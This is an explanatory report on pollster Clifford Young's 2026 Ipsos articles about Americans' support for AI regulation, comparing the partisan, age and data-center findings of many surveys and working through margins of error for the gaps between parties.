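# Clifford Young on American public support for AI regulation and its partisan patterns

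## Who is Clifford Young, and what has he said about Americans and AI regulation?

Clifford Young is a pollster and the chair of Ipsos Public Affairs, the political and social polling arm of the research company Ipsos. He interprets the firm's polls, including the national Reuters/Ipsos poll, for journalists, companies and officials. In 2026 he wrote three short articles on AI with Bernard Mendez, a data journalist at Ipsos. Young and Mendez argue that Republicans and Democrats both want the government to regulate AI, though they differ on some of the aims, and that economic damage from AI could turn voters of both parties against AI companies.

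Young is chair of Ipsos Public Affairs and Strategic Insights. He has built businesses in the United States and Brazil, according to *Clifford Young*, a profile by the business research organisation The Conference Board. He is a professor at Texas A&M's Bush School and has also taught public opinion, forecasting and decision science at the University of São Paulo, Columbia and Johns Hopkins. With Kathryn Ziemer he wrote *Polls, Pollsters, and Public Opinion* (Cambridge University Press), a guide for people who use polling to make decisions. Another book, *Nativist Nation*, which De Gruyter scheduled for September 2025, is about populism, grievance and identity in American politics. Young returns to those themes in the AI articles, where he treats AI largely as a new target of an older distrust.

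### The three articles

Each article pairs five charts with a few lines of commentary. The commentary includes very few numbers, so most of the data behind Young's claims has to come from the polls themselves.

Ipsos' *What Americans agree on about AI* came first; it was online by May 1, 2026, and probably dates from April. Young and Mendez begin by pointing out that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment or a major environmental disaster, nor has it sharply raised productivity or cured a major disease. They think neither party's base has formed a strong opinion of AI because there is so little to judge it by. They still see common ground in wanting AI to be regulated and developed more slowly. They also introduce "AI populism", their term for a politics that turns anger at elites and large companies against AI.

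The next article, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, appeared between May 26 and June 8, 2026, judging by its place in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Ipsos' newest-first list of its work. Young and Mendez compare Americans with people in 31 other countries. Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, and they were more pessimistic than most about jobs and online disinformation. Canadians, Australians and Britons shared much of this pessimism. To explain it, Young and Mendez write that AI rests on "weak social pillars": many Americans see AI as a danger to their jobs and even to humanity, and they already believe that the economy favours the rich and powerful.

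Ipsos published the last of the three, *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers*, on June 12, 2026. Young and Mendez found that more people in both parties oppose than support new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. They call this a rare area of partisan agreement and add that many political issues have grown more divisive over time.

### How the argument fits together

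Together, the articles make five linked claims. The first four describe public opinion in the first half of 2026, and the fifth is a forecast.

**Opinion is mixed but leans negative.** Young and Mendez report that 35% of Americans called AI's effect on society negative, 10% called it positive, and a majority called it mixed. People who answered "mixed" may be ambivalent rather than indifferent. In a September 2025 survey by Ipsos (2025), 65% of recent users of AI tools agreed that they did not always trust the tools but used them anyway, and 73% liked using them for personal tasks. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found similar ambivalence worldwide, with excitement and nervousness almost level and often felt by the same people.

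Other pollsters also find that Americans lean negative on AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of the data publication Our World in Data compared five surveys with different wordings, and in every one more Americans were negative than positive. The size of the middle group depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. When the Pew Research Center offered one, 37% chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which most Americans called AI bad for society, which sounds harsher than "mixed". Opinion may have hardened since the spring, but the change of question could also explain some of the difference,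 so the two polls alone cannot show whether it did.

Young and Mendez are not quite consistent about how settled public opinion on AI is. In the first article they call it "somewhat up for grabs" and say that what AI does to people personally will shape it. A month or two later they write that the backlash will last as long as AI does, but add that views will stay negative until Americans feel the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. That condition makes the two statements compatible, though the later one puts more emphasis on the backlash lasting.

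**Both parties want regulation and restraint.** Young and Mendez say that partisans support regulation for economic stability and public safety. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 61% supported regulation for economic stability and 68% for public safety, with support in both parties. Americans also prefer slower, more careful development to Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" approach.

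Other Ipsos write-ups from the same months put more emphasis on disagreement. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, an index of the firm's AI research, lists a February 2, 2026 piece whose headline describes a new partisan split over the government's role in regulating AI. Another, from March 16, reports that most Americans want regulation but that the parties differ on how to do it. Young's claim can still hold if it is about whether the government should act, but it is much less informative about how far the government should go.

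**The parties split where AI touches an older dispute.** The examples in the articles are discrimination, the environment and the size of government. Democrats worry more about the environmental effects of data centers, and Republicans are more willing to accept a smaller role for government. People with no settled opinion on AI may already have one on climate or business regulation, and apply it when a question about AI raises the subject. If so, agreement in principle could shrink once legislators write a bill, because the bill has to take a position on some of these disputes. A proposal confined to public safety would have the best chance of keeping both parties' support.

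**Neither party has won the public's trust on AI.** At least half of Democrats and at least half of Republicans were unsure which party's approach to AI they preferred. Young and Mendez take this as a sign that there are few trusted political voices on the subject. But people who are unsure don't necessarily distrust both parties. A voter who had never heard either party discuss AI would give the same answer, and there were presumably many such voters in mid-2026.

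**Economic harm could unite voters in AI populism.** For this forecast by Young and Mendez to come true, AI would have to cause serious job losses, people would have to blame a handful of large companies, and politicians would have to channel the resentment. Young and Mendez note that some populist lawmakers in both parties have already taken up the theme. Ipsos' *Know the New America & Beyond* (2026), an August newsletter without Young's byline, reports that 55% of American workers expected AI to take away job opportunities and 11% expected it to create them, but only 6% thought it would replace their own job. The forecast depends on whether more workers come to expect that AI will replace their own jobs, since general pessimism about the labour market is already widespread and has not yet produced the movement Young and Mendez describe.

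### Where the numbers come from

Ipsos collects its American data in more than one way, and the differences affect how much weight a partisan comparison can bear.

KnowledgePanel is Ipsos's online survey panel. Ipsos draws a random sample of US postal addresses, recruits panel members from those households, and then picks people from the panel for each survey. In this method, called probability sampling, people are invited by chance rather than signing themselves up. The research group Epoch AI used the panel to survey 2,015 adults on October 9–11, 2026. Epoch AI (2026) explains that the method reduces self-selection bias, the distortion that arises when people who volunteer for a survey differ from those who don't. As a check, the survey's list of services included a made-up AI service, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to use it. For an earlier Epoch AI survey in July, Ipsos (2026) describes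 the 1,747 respondents as a nationally representative probability sample.

The Ipsos Consumer Tracker is a recurring survey of roughly 1,000 adults on consumer and social questions, which Ipsos started in April 2020 and had run 125 times by September 2025. In early 2026 Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,085 adults in most waves and 1,290 in one. The respondents come from Ipsos's own online panel, from partner companies' panels, and from "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are doing something else online. Ipsos sets targets for the mix of respondents rather than drawing them from a list of the whole population. It then weights the answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample matches census figures on gender, age, race and ethnicity, region and education.

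That list does not include party. Weighting can give the tracker the right share of older women or college graduates, but it does not ensure that Republicans who answer online surveys think like those who never do. Its interviews are also only in English. These limits do not make its results wrong, and the tracker is useful for following change because it repeats the same question every few months. But its partisan gaps deserve more caution than those from a random sample of the same size.

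The comparisons with other countries come from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey of attitudes to AI. The fifth edition, in 2026, covered 32 countries. The survey is much more relevant to the mood of Americans as a whole, and therefore to the first claim in Young's argument, than to the differences between parties.

### Margin of error and the partisan gap

Any sample can differ from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone can move a result, here at 95% confidence: if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin is

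1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The margins for Republicans and Democrats are wider because each group is much smaller than the whole sample. In a 2023 Ipsos poll, the margin was 6.5 points for Republicans and 5.6 points for Democrats, which by the formula corresponds to about 230 and 310 people.

A partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer, carries the uncertainty of both groups. Luck might push one figure up and the other down, but it is unlikely to push both to their limits at once, so the two margins do not simply add. One squares them, adds the squares and takes the root:

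√(6.5² + 5.6²) = √(42.25 + 31.36) ≈ 8.6 points.

Suppose 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in that poll had favoured some rule. The gap would be 7 points, with a range from about −1.6 to 15.6. That range includes zero, so the parties might not differ at all. A 12-point gap would have a range from 3.4 to 20.6, and chance alone would be a poor explanation for it.

Larger samples make it easier to tell a real partisan gap from chance. In June 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked 4,531 adults whether they worried about AI taking jobs in their household, and 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said they did, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The margin of error for the whole sample was 2 points. If each party made up about a third of the respondents, the margin was about 3.5 points for each party and 4.9 for the gap between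 them. The 14-point gap was far too large to be due to chance.

Ipsos says a margin of error does not apply to the Consumer Tracker because the calculation assumes a random sample. It reports a "credibility interval" instead, which estimates precision using a statistical model. For the September 2025 wave of 1,082 adults, this was 3.6 points, or 5.1 after an adjustment for uneven weights. Weighting reduced precision so that, by Ipsos's own measure, the 1,082 interviews held about as much information as 720 equally weighted ones. If one treats the 5.1 points as a margin of error and again assumes each party makes up a third of the sample, a partisan gap in a single wave would have to exceed about 12 points to safely rule out chance. This rough yardstick leaves out any bias in who answers.

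A small gap between the parties in a small poll is weak evidence for Young's claim that they agree, because a real difference could fall within the margin of error. The claim requires a majority in each party that exceeds 50% by more than that party's own margin of error. In the 2023 poll, that would have meant more than 56.5% of Republicans and more than 55.6% of Democrats.

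## How many Americans want AI regulated, and do both parties agree?

About two-thirds of Americans want the government to regulate AI, or to regulate it more than it does now. Most Democrats and most Republicans agree, though the Republican majority is usually smaller. On one question in early 2026, it was small enough that it could have been due to sampling error.

In their first article for Ipsos, Young and Mendez call the desire for AI oversight "a rare point of common ground". They mention two aims of regulation, economic stability and public safety, the same two that Ipsos asked about in an August 2025 poll.

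### The August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll

Ipsos interviewed 4,446 adults from KnowledgePanel on August 13–18, 2025, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The press release that Young's colleagues Alec Tyson and Annaleise Azevedo Lohr wrote for Ipsos gives only national figures. The party figures come from the full tables published by Ipsos (2025):

| Question and answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
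|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI to ensure public safety (agree) | 68% | 78% | 69% | 67% |
| Government should regulate AI to ensure economic stability (agree) | 61% | 69% | 62% | 60% |
| AI putting too many people out of work permanently (concerned) | 71% | 78% | 70% | 67% |
| AI will have unpredictable consequences people cannot control (agree) | 67% | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Placing fewer restrictions on developing and using AI (oppose) | 70% | 76% | 67% | 71% |

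The sample included 1,346 Democrats and 1,393 Republicans, giving a margin of error of just under 3 points for each party. Ipsos also weighted the answers by party, which it does not do for the Consumer Tracker. The Republican majorities for regulation are therefore reliable. Democrats were more in favour, by 9 points on public safety and 7 on economic stability, and both gaps are too large to be explained by chance. Democrats were also more likely to strongly agree with regulating AI for public safety, at 40% compared with 31% of Republicans.

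Few people in either party objected to regulating AI. Among Republicans, 16% disagreed with regulation for public safety and 18% disagreed with regulation for economic stability. On economic stability, more Americans said they didn't know (21%) than disagreed (17%).

Calling this agreement "rare" also seems fairly accurate. In the same poll, 12% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans agreed that illegal immigrants should be held in detention camps while they await deportation hearings, and 9% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans supported raising tariffs even if prices increase. Those gaps are more than 50 points, compared with 7 to 9 points on AI regulation. But majorities of both parties (72% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans) also opposed cutting taxes if it meant more government borrowing. Agreement on AI regulation is unusual compared with the issues that dominate campaigns, but less unusual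 compared with everything a pollster might ask about.

### Do both parties want AI to slow down?

The Ipsos figure closest to Young's claim about restraint comes from the spring 2026 Consumer Tracker. Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI* reports that 66% believed AI development "needs to slow down". The article also describes these people as thinking the pace is too fast, which is slightly different, since someone can find the pace uncomfortable and still think slowing down would be a mistake. Indeed, 76% said people need to keep up with AI's advances.

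Some of the 66% may also reflect unease about change in general. When Ipsos had last asked a question that wasn't about AI but about the pace of change, the previous September, 80% of Americans thought the world was changing too fast.

The article gives no party figures, so the claim that both parties want restraint needs support from elsewhere. In September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the news agency and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The result is close to Ipsos's, even though the answer choices were more balanced and gave respondents an easy way to say the pace was fine. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes concern about the speed as bipartisan.

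Fox News polls found similar results. Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach in December 2025, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour rapid progress, but most Republicans still chose caution. In May 2026, Fox News found that 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans prioritised protecting the public interest.

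Americans who want AI development restrained disagree about how far to go. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, gave people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. The most popular, chosen by 47%, was to slow down, but another 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

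### What other pollsters found on regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said "too little" and only 8% "too much". Those who said "too little" included 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans.

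The survey had 510 Republicans, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points after accounting for weighting, so the true Republican figure could be just below half. The independent figure is also uncertain, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center later published tables that give 61% for the same wave. The two documents may have used different rules to classify people who didn't state a party. Those tables included only 162 independents, so neither figure for independents is very reliable.

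Those later tables also cover a second wave of 1,320 adults, surveyed from June 16 to July 19, 2026. This time 68% said "too little", including 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans. The Republican figure was now above 50% by more than its margin of error. It is less certain that overall opinion had changed, because the estimated rise was 2.5 points before rounding, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7. Most of the respondents were the same people as in the spring.

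Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts support for more regulation at 66% in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more, as did 62% of frequent AI users.

Rasmussen Reports, a polling firm that leans right, got about the same result as Navigator, a progressive polling project. Rasmussen's *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on September 22, 2026, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI.

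### How the wording changes the answer

Asking people whether they agree that the government should regulate AI "to ensure public safety" has two problems. First, some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Second, the wording implies that regulation would deliver public safety, which few people oppose, without mentioning any drawbacks.

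Another question in the August 2025 poll partly checks for a habit of agreeing. Ipsos asked whether people supported "placing fewer restrictions around how AI systems are developed and used". Such a habit would have raised support, yet 70% opposed the proposal, including 67% of Republicans. The question also named no benefit. The result is probably better evidence for Young's claim than the two questions about regulation, although people who oppose fewer restrictions may be content with the current ones.

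Polls that ask about "too little", "more" and "some role" measure different things. A Republican who wants modest federal rules and believes the government already has them would agree that the government should regulate AI, but she would tell Annenberg that the government had done about the right amount and would not ask Navigator for more. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% of Republicans answered "about the right amount", against 13% of Democrats, and only 7% of Republicans answered "too much". So 91% of Republicans were not complaining of overregulation, even though barely half wanted the government to do more.

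Support for AI regulation depends on how much government involvement a poll asks about. Ipsos' *Americans still have a complicated relationship with AI*, from early 2025, reports that 85% saw a role for the federal government in regulation and oversight, but they were evenly split on whether it should be major or minor. Similarly, in Gallup's 2025 survey, 97% wanted AI safety and security to be subject to rules, but only 54% said the government should create them.

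Wording affects the partisan gap as well as the total. Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to answer "too little" in Annenberg's spring survey and 13 points more likely to answer "more" in Navigator's, compared with gaps of 7 and 9 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. A likely reason is that people who answer "too little" or "more" are judging the current government, which a Republican president leads. Republicans may hesitate to criticise it even if they like the idea of regulation.

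Naming politicians widens the gap much further. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. Though large, that 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight.

Roser's comparison of five surveys illustrates how much question wording can change the results of polls on AI. In the Gallup and Pew surveys, which offered a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive one. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% said more good. That share is almost four times as large, too big a difference to be explained by growing enthusiasm alone. Yet all five surveys leaned the same way. On regulation, too, the direction of opinion is much more reliable than any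 single percentage.

Support also varies within a single survey. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026, and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support ranging from 59% to 78%. The highest figure came from a question that paired mandatory standards with a weak alternative, no regulation. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. When the alternative was voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65% supported required review and 22% supported voluntary review.

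### Do the majorities survive when regulation has a cost?

Majorities in both parties support AI rules even if they slow development. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% each of Republicans and independents. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The word "maintain" is a weakness in the question because it suggests that adequate rules already exist and that removing them is the risky option.

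Quinnipiac avoided that problem in September 2026 by asking about a new requirement. In its poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. But most Americans already want AI to slow down, so many of them would not see a slowdown as a drawback.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Respondents first read a briefing on AI, then considered a proposal to require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test before anyone can use them. The government or an approved third party would run the tests. Respondents then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it, alternating between the two sides, before giving a final answer.

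The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full wording of the opposing arguments, which many respondents found convincing. One was that testing would raise costs for businesses, which would pass them on to consumers, and that excessive caution would hurt innovation. It convinced 60% of respondents, including 65% of Republicans. Another was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests, which 69% found convincing.

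Even so, 79% favoured the proposal at the end. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports support from 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, with the total almost unchanged from 2024. Since 69% found the warning about bias convincing, at least 48% must have accepted this objection to regulation and still favoured testing.

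This is the best evidence that support for regulation is more than agreement with a pleasant slogan, but the survey has flaws. Some of the supporting arguments described real people who had lost benefits or been denied medical treatment, while the opposing ones were mostly abstract. The respondents also came from opt-in panels, which people join by choice. Roser excluded all such polls from his comparison because they can produce badly biased results. The AI Policy Institute's poll has the same weakness. Gallup and Quinnipiac used random samples, so the finding that most people support regulation even when it involves a trade-off doesn't depend on opt-in panels, but the finding that they still support it after hearing arguments from both sides does.

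Support looks far less secure if regulation means losing to China. In what is probably an older poll, the research firm Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if other countries like China took the lead. Staying at the frontier won by 43% to 35%, and both parties were internally divided. Voters strongly favored caution in the Fox News poll of December 2025, which also mentioned China, but Fox News didn't tell them that caution would put China ahead.

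Gallup's respondents hadn't resolved this conflict either. While 80% would accept slower development for the sake of rules, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views. Safety may do better today than it did in Public First's poll, since about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC survey considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China. But people can rate many goals as important without having to give one up. A new poll with Public First's wording would be more informative than another poll asking whether people want AI to be safe.

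### How much does regulation matter to voters?

About two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but far fewer considered it a top priority. In October 2026, Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on most. AI was among the choices of 21%, about as many as chose crime or taxes. Far more people were concerned with money or health: 61% picked living costs and inflation, 44% picked the economy and jobs, and 41% picked healthcare.

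That share is growing quickly, however, from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Voters can express this preference without giving anything up when the candidates agree, or when AI is the only issue in the question. A legislator deciding whether to defy an AI company would want to know how many people would change their vote over the issue and, if the legislator is a Republican, how many of those people are Republicans.

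## Where do views split by party, age and education?

Democrats and Republicans differ most on AI questions that involve the environment, discrimination or the size of government, and barely differ on preventing harm or job losses. The gap between them seems to be growing, mostly because Democrats have become more worried while Republicans have changed little. Age affects how people feel about AI much more than whether they want it regulated. Pollsters have published very little about differences by education.

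In their June 2026 article for Ipsos, Young and Mendez wrote that the main partisan differences over data centers fall "along pre-existing fault lines". Ipsos had asked about AI regulation more generally in two Consumer Tracker waves earlier that year. The results, which Ipsos reported separately from Young's articles, are a useful test of his idea.

### How big are the partisan gaps?

On January 27–28, 2026, Ipsos asked 1,085 adults how much of a role government should have in overseeing AI. Half said a major role, 41% a minor one and 9% none (Ipsos, 2026). The share choosing a major role was 38% in April 2023 and 43% in January 2025. Ipsos' *A partisan split has opened in the need for government* shows that 62% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans wanted a major role. A year earlier, the parties were a few points apart.

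On March 10–11, Ipsos asked another 1,085 adults how the federal government should regulate AI, if at all, and let them choose several answers from a list. Ipsos (2026) reports that 10% said the government should not regulate AI. Ipsos' *Most Americans agree the government should regulate AI* gives party figures for four of the aims:

| What government should do | All | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
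|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate AI's environmental impacts (March) | 41% | 56% | 28% | 28 points |
| Have a major role in overseeing AI (January) | 50% | 62% | 39% | 23 points |
| Ensure AI is fair and doesn't discriminate (March) | 39% | 47% | 33% | 14 points |
| Ensure AI doesn't cause widespread job losses (March) | 49% | 52% | 47% | 5 points |
| Ensure AI outputs don't cause harm (March) | 63% | 67% | 63% | 4 points |

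The January wave had a credibility interval of 3.6 points, according to EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026). The September 2025 wave had the same interval, so the same rough threshold of 12 points for a partisan gap applies. The gaps on the environment and on a major role are well above 12 points, and the gap on discrimination is just above. The gaps on job losses and harm could easily be due to chance.

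A random sample of similar size would allow a lower threshold. For a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,262 adults in late June, Ipsos (2026) gives margins of error of 4.9 points for Republicans and 5.3 for Democrats, so the margin for the gap between them is about 7 points. Even by that lower threshold, the parties did not clearly differ on job losses or harm.

The March percentages probably understate support for each aim, because people who didn't pick an item from the list may still favour it. In January, 72% agreed that the government should take action to prevent job losses from AI, but in March only 49% picked job losses from the list. Similarly, 28% of Republicans picked environmental review as a job for federal regulators, but the other 72% do not necessarily oppose it.

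Young's idea fits the three largest gaps, since the parties were arguing about the environment, discrimination and the size of government long before AI. It fits job losses less well, because the parties were only 5 points apart on them despite an equally familiar dispute over whether the government should intervene to protect workers. Perhaps protecting jobs now appeals to many Republicans, or perhaps people see job losses from AI as a harm to prevent rather than a matter of economic policy.

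The January result also suggests less agreement between the parties than Young and Mendez emphasised in the following months. In its write-up, Ipsos raised the possibility that regulation would become "a political football rather than a technical consensus". There is still some agreement. Only 9% of adults wanted the government to have no role, so most of the Republicans who didn't want a major role must have wanted a minor one. In the Annenberg survey that began a few weeks later, about half of Republicans said the government had done too little. Many Republicans seem to want more regulation than there is now but less than Democrats want. They could support a bill that requires AI companies to report accidents but oppose one that requires a government licence for each new model.

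### Data centers

Young and Mendez discuss fault lines most fully in relation to data centers, where they see the parties divided over the environment and the role of government. But they conclude that data centers are "not yet a divisive political issue".

Their commentary doesn't name a poll, but they probably used the June Reuters/Ipsos poll that also asked about job losses in people's households. Reuters had reported that poll's data center results the day before the commentary. Ipsos surveyed 4,531 people on June 3–8, including 1,338 Democrats and 1,463 Republicans. Ipsos (2026) gives margins of error of 2.7 points for Democrats and 2.6 for Republicans, which makes the margin for the gap between the parties about 3.7 points.

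Volcovici and Lange report in *Americans wary of AI-driven data center boom, Reuters/Ipsos poll shows* that 33% agreed that building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, while 64% disagreed. Ipsos also found that 57% opposed a data center in their own community, including two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans. The gap of roughly 17 points between the parties is much too large to be due to chance.

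The 64% disagreed with a statement about building data centers rapidly, so they may include people who would welcome slower construction. The question about a local data center is clearer, and it supports a weaker claim of bipartisan opposition. Most Democrats oppose a local data center, as do about half of Republicans, while the other Republicans include those with no opinion. Young and Mendez are right that Republicans are more likely to oppose data centers than support them.

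Opposition to new local data centers then grew from 49% of adult citizens in February and March to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Only 14% were in favour. Opposition was higher among Democrats (69%) than among Republicans (54%) or independents (53%). Because the survey had only about 500 Republicans, the true share of Republicans opposed could be slightly below half, but the 15-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about twice its margin of error.

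A July poll by Public First for Politico found much less opposition among Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that 53% of people who voted for Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within 3 miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Trump voters and Republicans are not quite the same group, and specifying a distance may change how people answer, so it is uncertain whether a majority of Republicans opposes local data centers. The partisan gap is more consistent, at 15 to 20 points in all three polls. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* also found the most opposition among Democrats and the least among Republicans, with opponents outnumbering supporters in both parties.

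The parties seem to disagree more about how to address the environmental effects of data centers than about whether those effects are a problem. In a spring 2026 wave of the Consumer Tracker, more than six in ten Americans cited environmental impacts and energy use as concerns about data centers. Democrats were much more likely to cite them, but about half of Republicans did too, according to Ipsos' *AI data centers are unpopular with most Americans*. Yet only 28% of Republicans had chosen environmental evaluation as a task for federal regulators in March. Some Republicans may worry about a data center's effect on the local water supply but prefer to leave the decision to the county. This would explain why opposition to construction is more bipartisan than support for federal rules. State politicians have already acted on that opposition. Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centers,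 though the governor vetoed the bill, and by the summer New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

### Is the partisan split growing?

Several pollsters have found a wider gap in 2026 than before, and in each case Democrats or liberals account for most of the change.

On Ipsos's question about a major role, for example, the party gap grew from a few points to 23 in a year. That is slightly more than chance would explain, since the uncertainty in a change between two waves is about 17 points. The national figure rose by 7 points. Ipsos doesn't give the earlier party figures, but if independents moved with the country and the two parties are about the same size, the figure rose by roughly 17 points among Democrats and fell by about 3 among Republicans.

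The idea of fault lines does not easily explain this increase. The parties have disagreed about the size of government for generations, so if that dispute were enough to divide people on AI, the gap should already have existed in January 2025. Many people seem to have connected the dispute to AI only during the following year.

Navigator Research found a similar change in support for more regulation. *Views of AI and data centers*, which probably dates from December 2025, found that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation. By October 2026, support had risen 11 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, widening the gap from 4 points to 13.

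According to the polling firm YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

In a September 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The 24-point gap between the parties partly reflects how strongly people feel, because a Republican who considers the risks "somewhat serious" isn't counted in the 29%. The parties were closer when people could express concern without choosing the strongest answer. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast.

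Not every survey fits the pattern. The gap on whether the government had done too little barely changed between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, going from 24 to 22 points. A Vanderbilt University poll of 1,032 adults on February 20–23 found slightly more support for regulation among Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%), according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. That difference could be due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a large Democratic lead. The evidence for a growing split is fairly good over a year or more but weak over a few months.

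Federal policy changed in the meantime. The White House's AI Action Plan opposed regulation in 2025, as the Program for Public Consultation noted, but a June 2026 executive order set out a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

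Voters often follow their party's leaders on subjects they know little about, and AI is probably one of them. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 15% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans didn't know which party had the better approach to the economy. Young and Mendez report that at least half of each party was unsure which had the better approach to AI. Trump's turn towards oversight could make Republicans more comfortable with regulation, or convince them that the government has done enough. Democrats might respond to voluntary commitments by demanding binding laws, which would widen the gap between the parties.

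So far there is little sign that leaders have changed Republican voters' minds. Most Republicans supported regulation in 2025 while the White House opposed it, and Navigator's Republican figure after the accord was only 2 points higher than in its earlier survey. Republican leaders had also sent mixed signals. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) recount in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 17 Republican governors opposed a 2025 plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax and spending bill. A clearer test would be a prominent bill on which the two parties' leaders took opposite sides.

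### Age

Young and Mendez say little about age or education because their articles are about party. Ipsos's published tables for the June poll break down answers by party and voter registration, not by age or education. Most of the evidence on age and education comes from other pollsters.

Young and old Americans support regulation about equally. In the Vanderbilt poll, 56% of people aged 18–29 and 58% of those 65 and older were in favour. Each group had perhaps 200 people, so the poll could have missed a real difference of 10 points, but it gives no evidence of one.

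Age groups differ more on data centers. Annenberg found that 70% of adults under 30 opposed new ones in their area in the summer of 2026, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. If each group made up about a fifth of the sample, the margin of error for this 13-point gap was around 11 points, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller.

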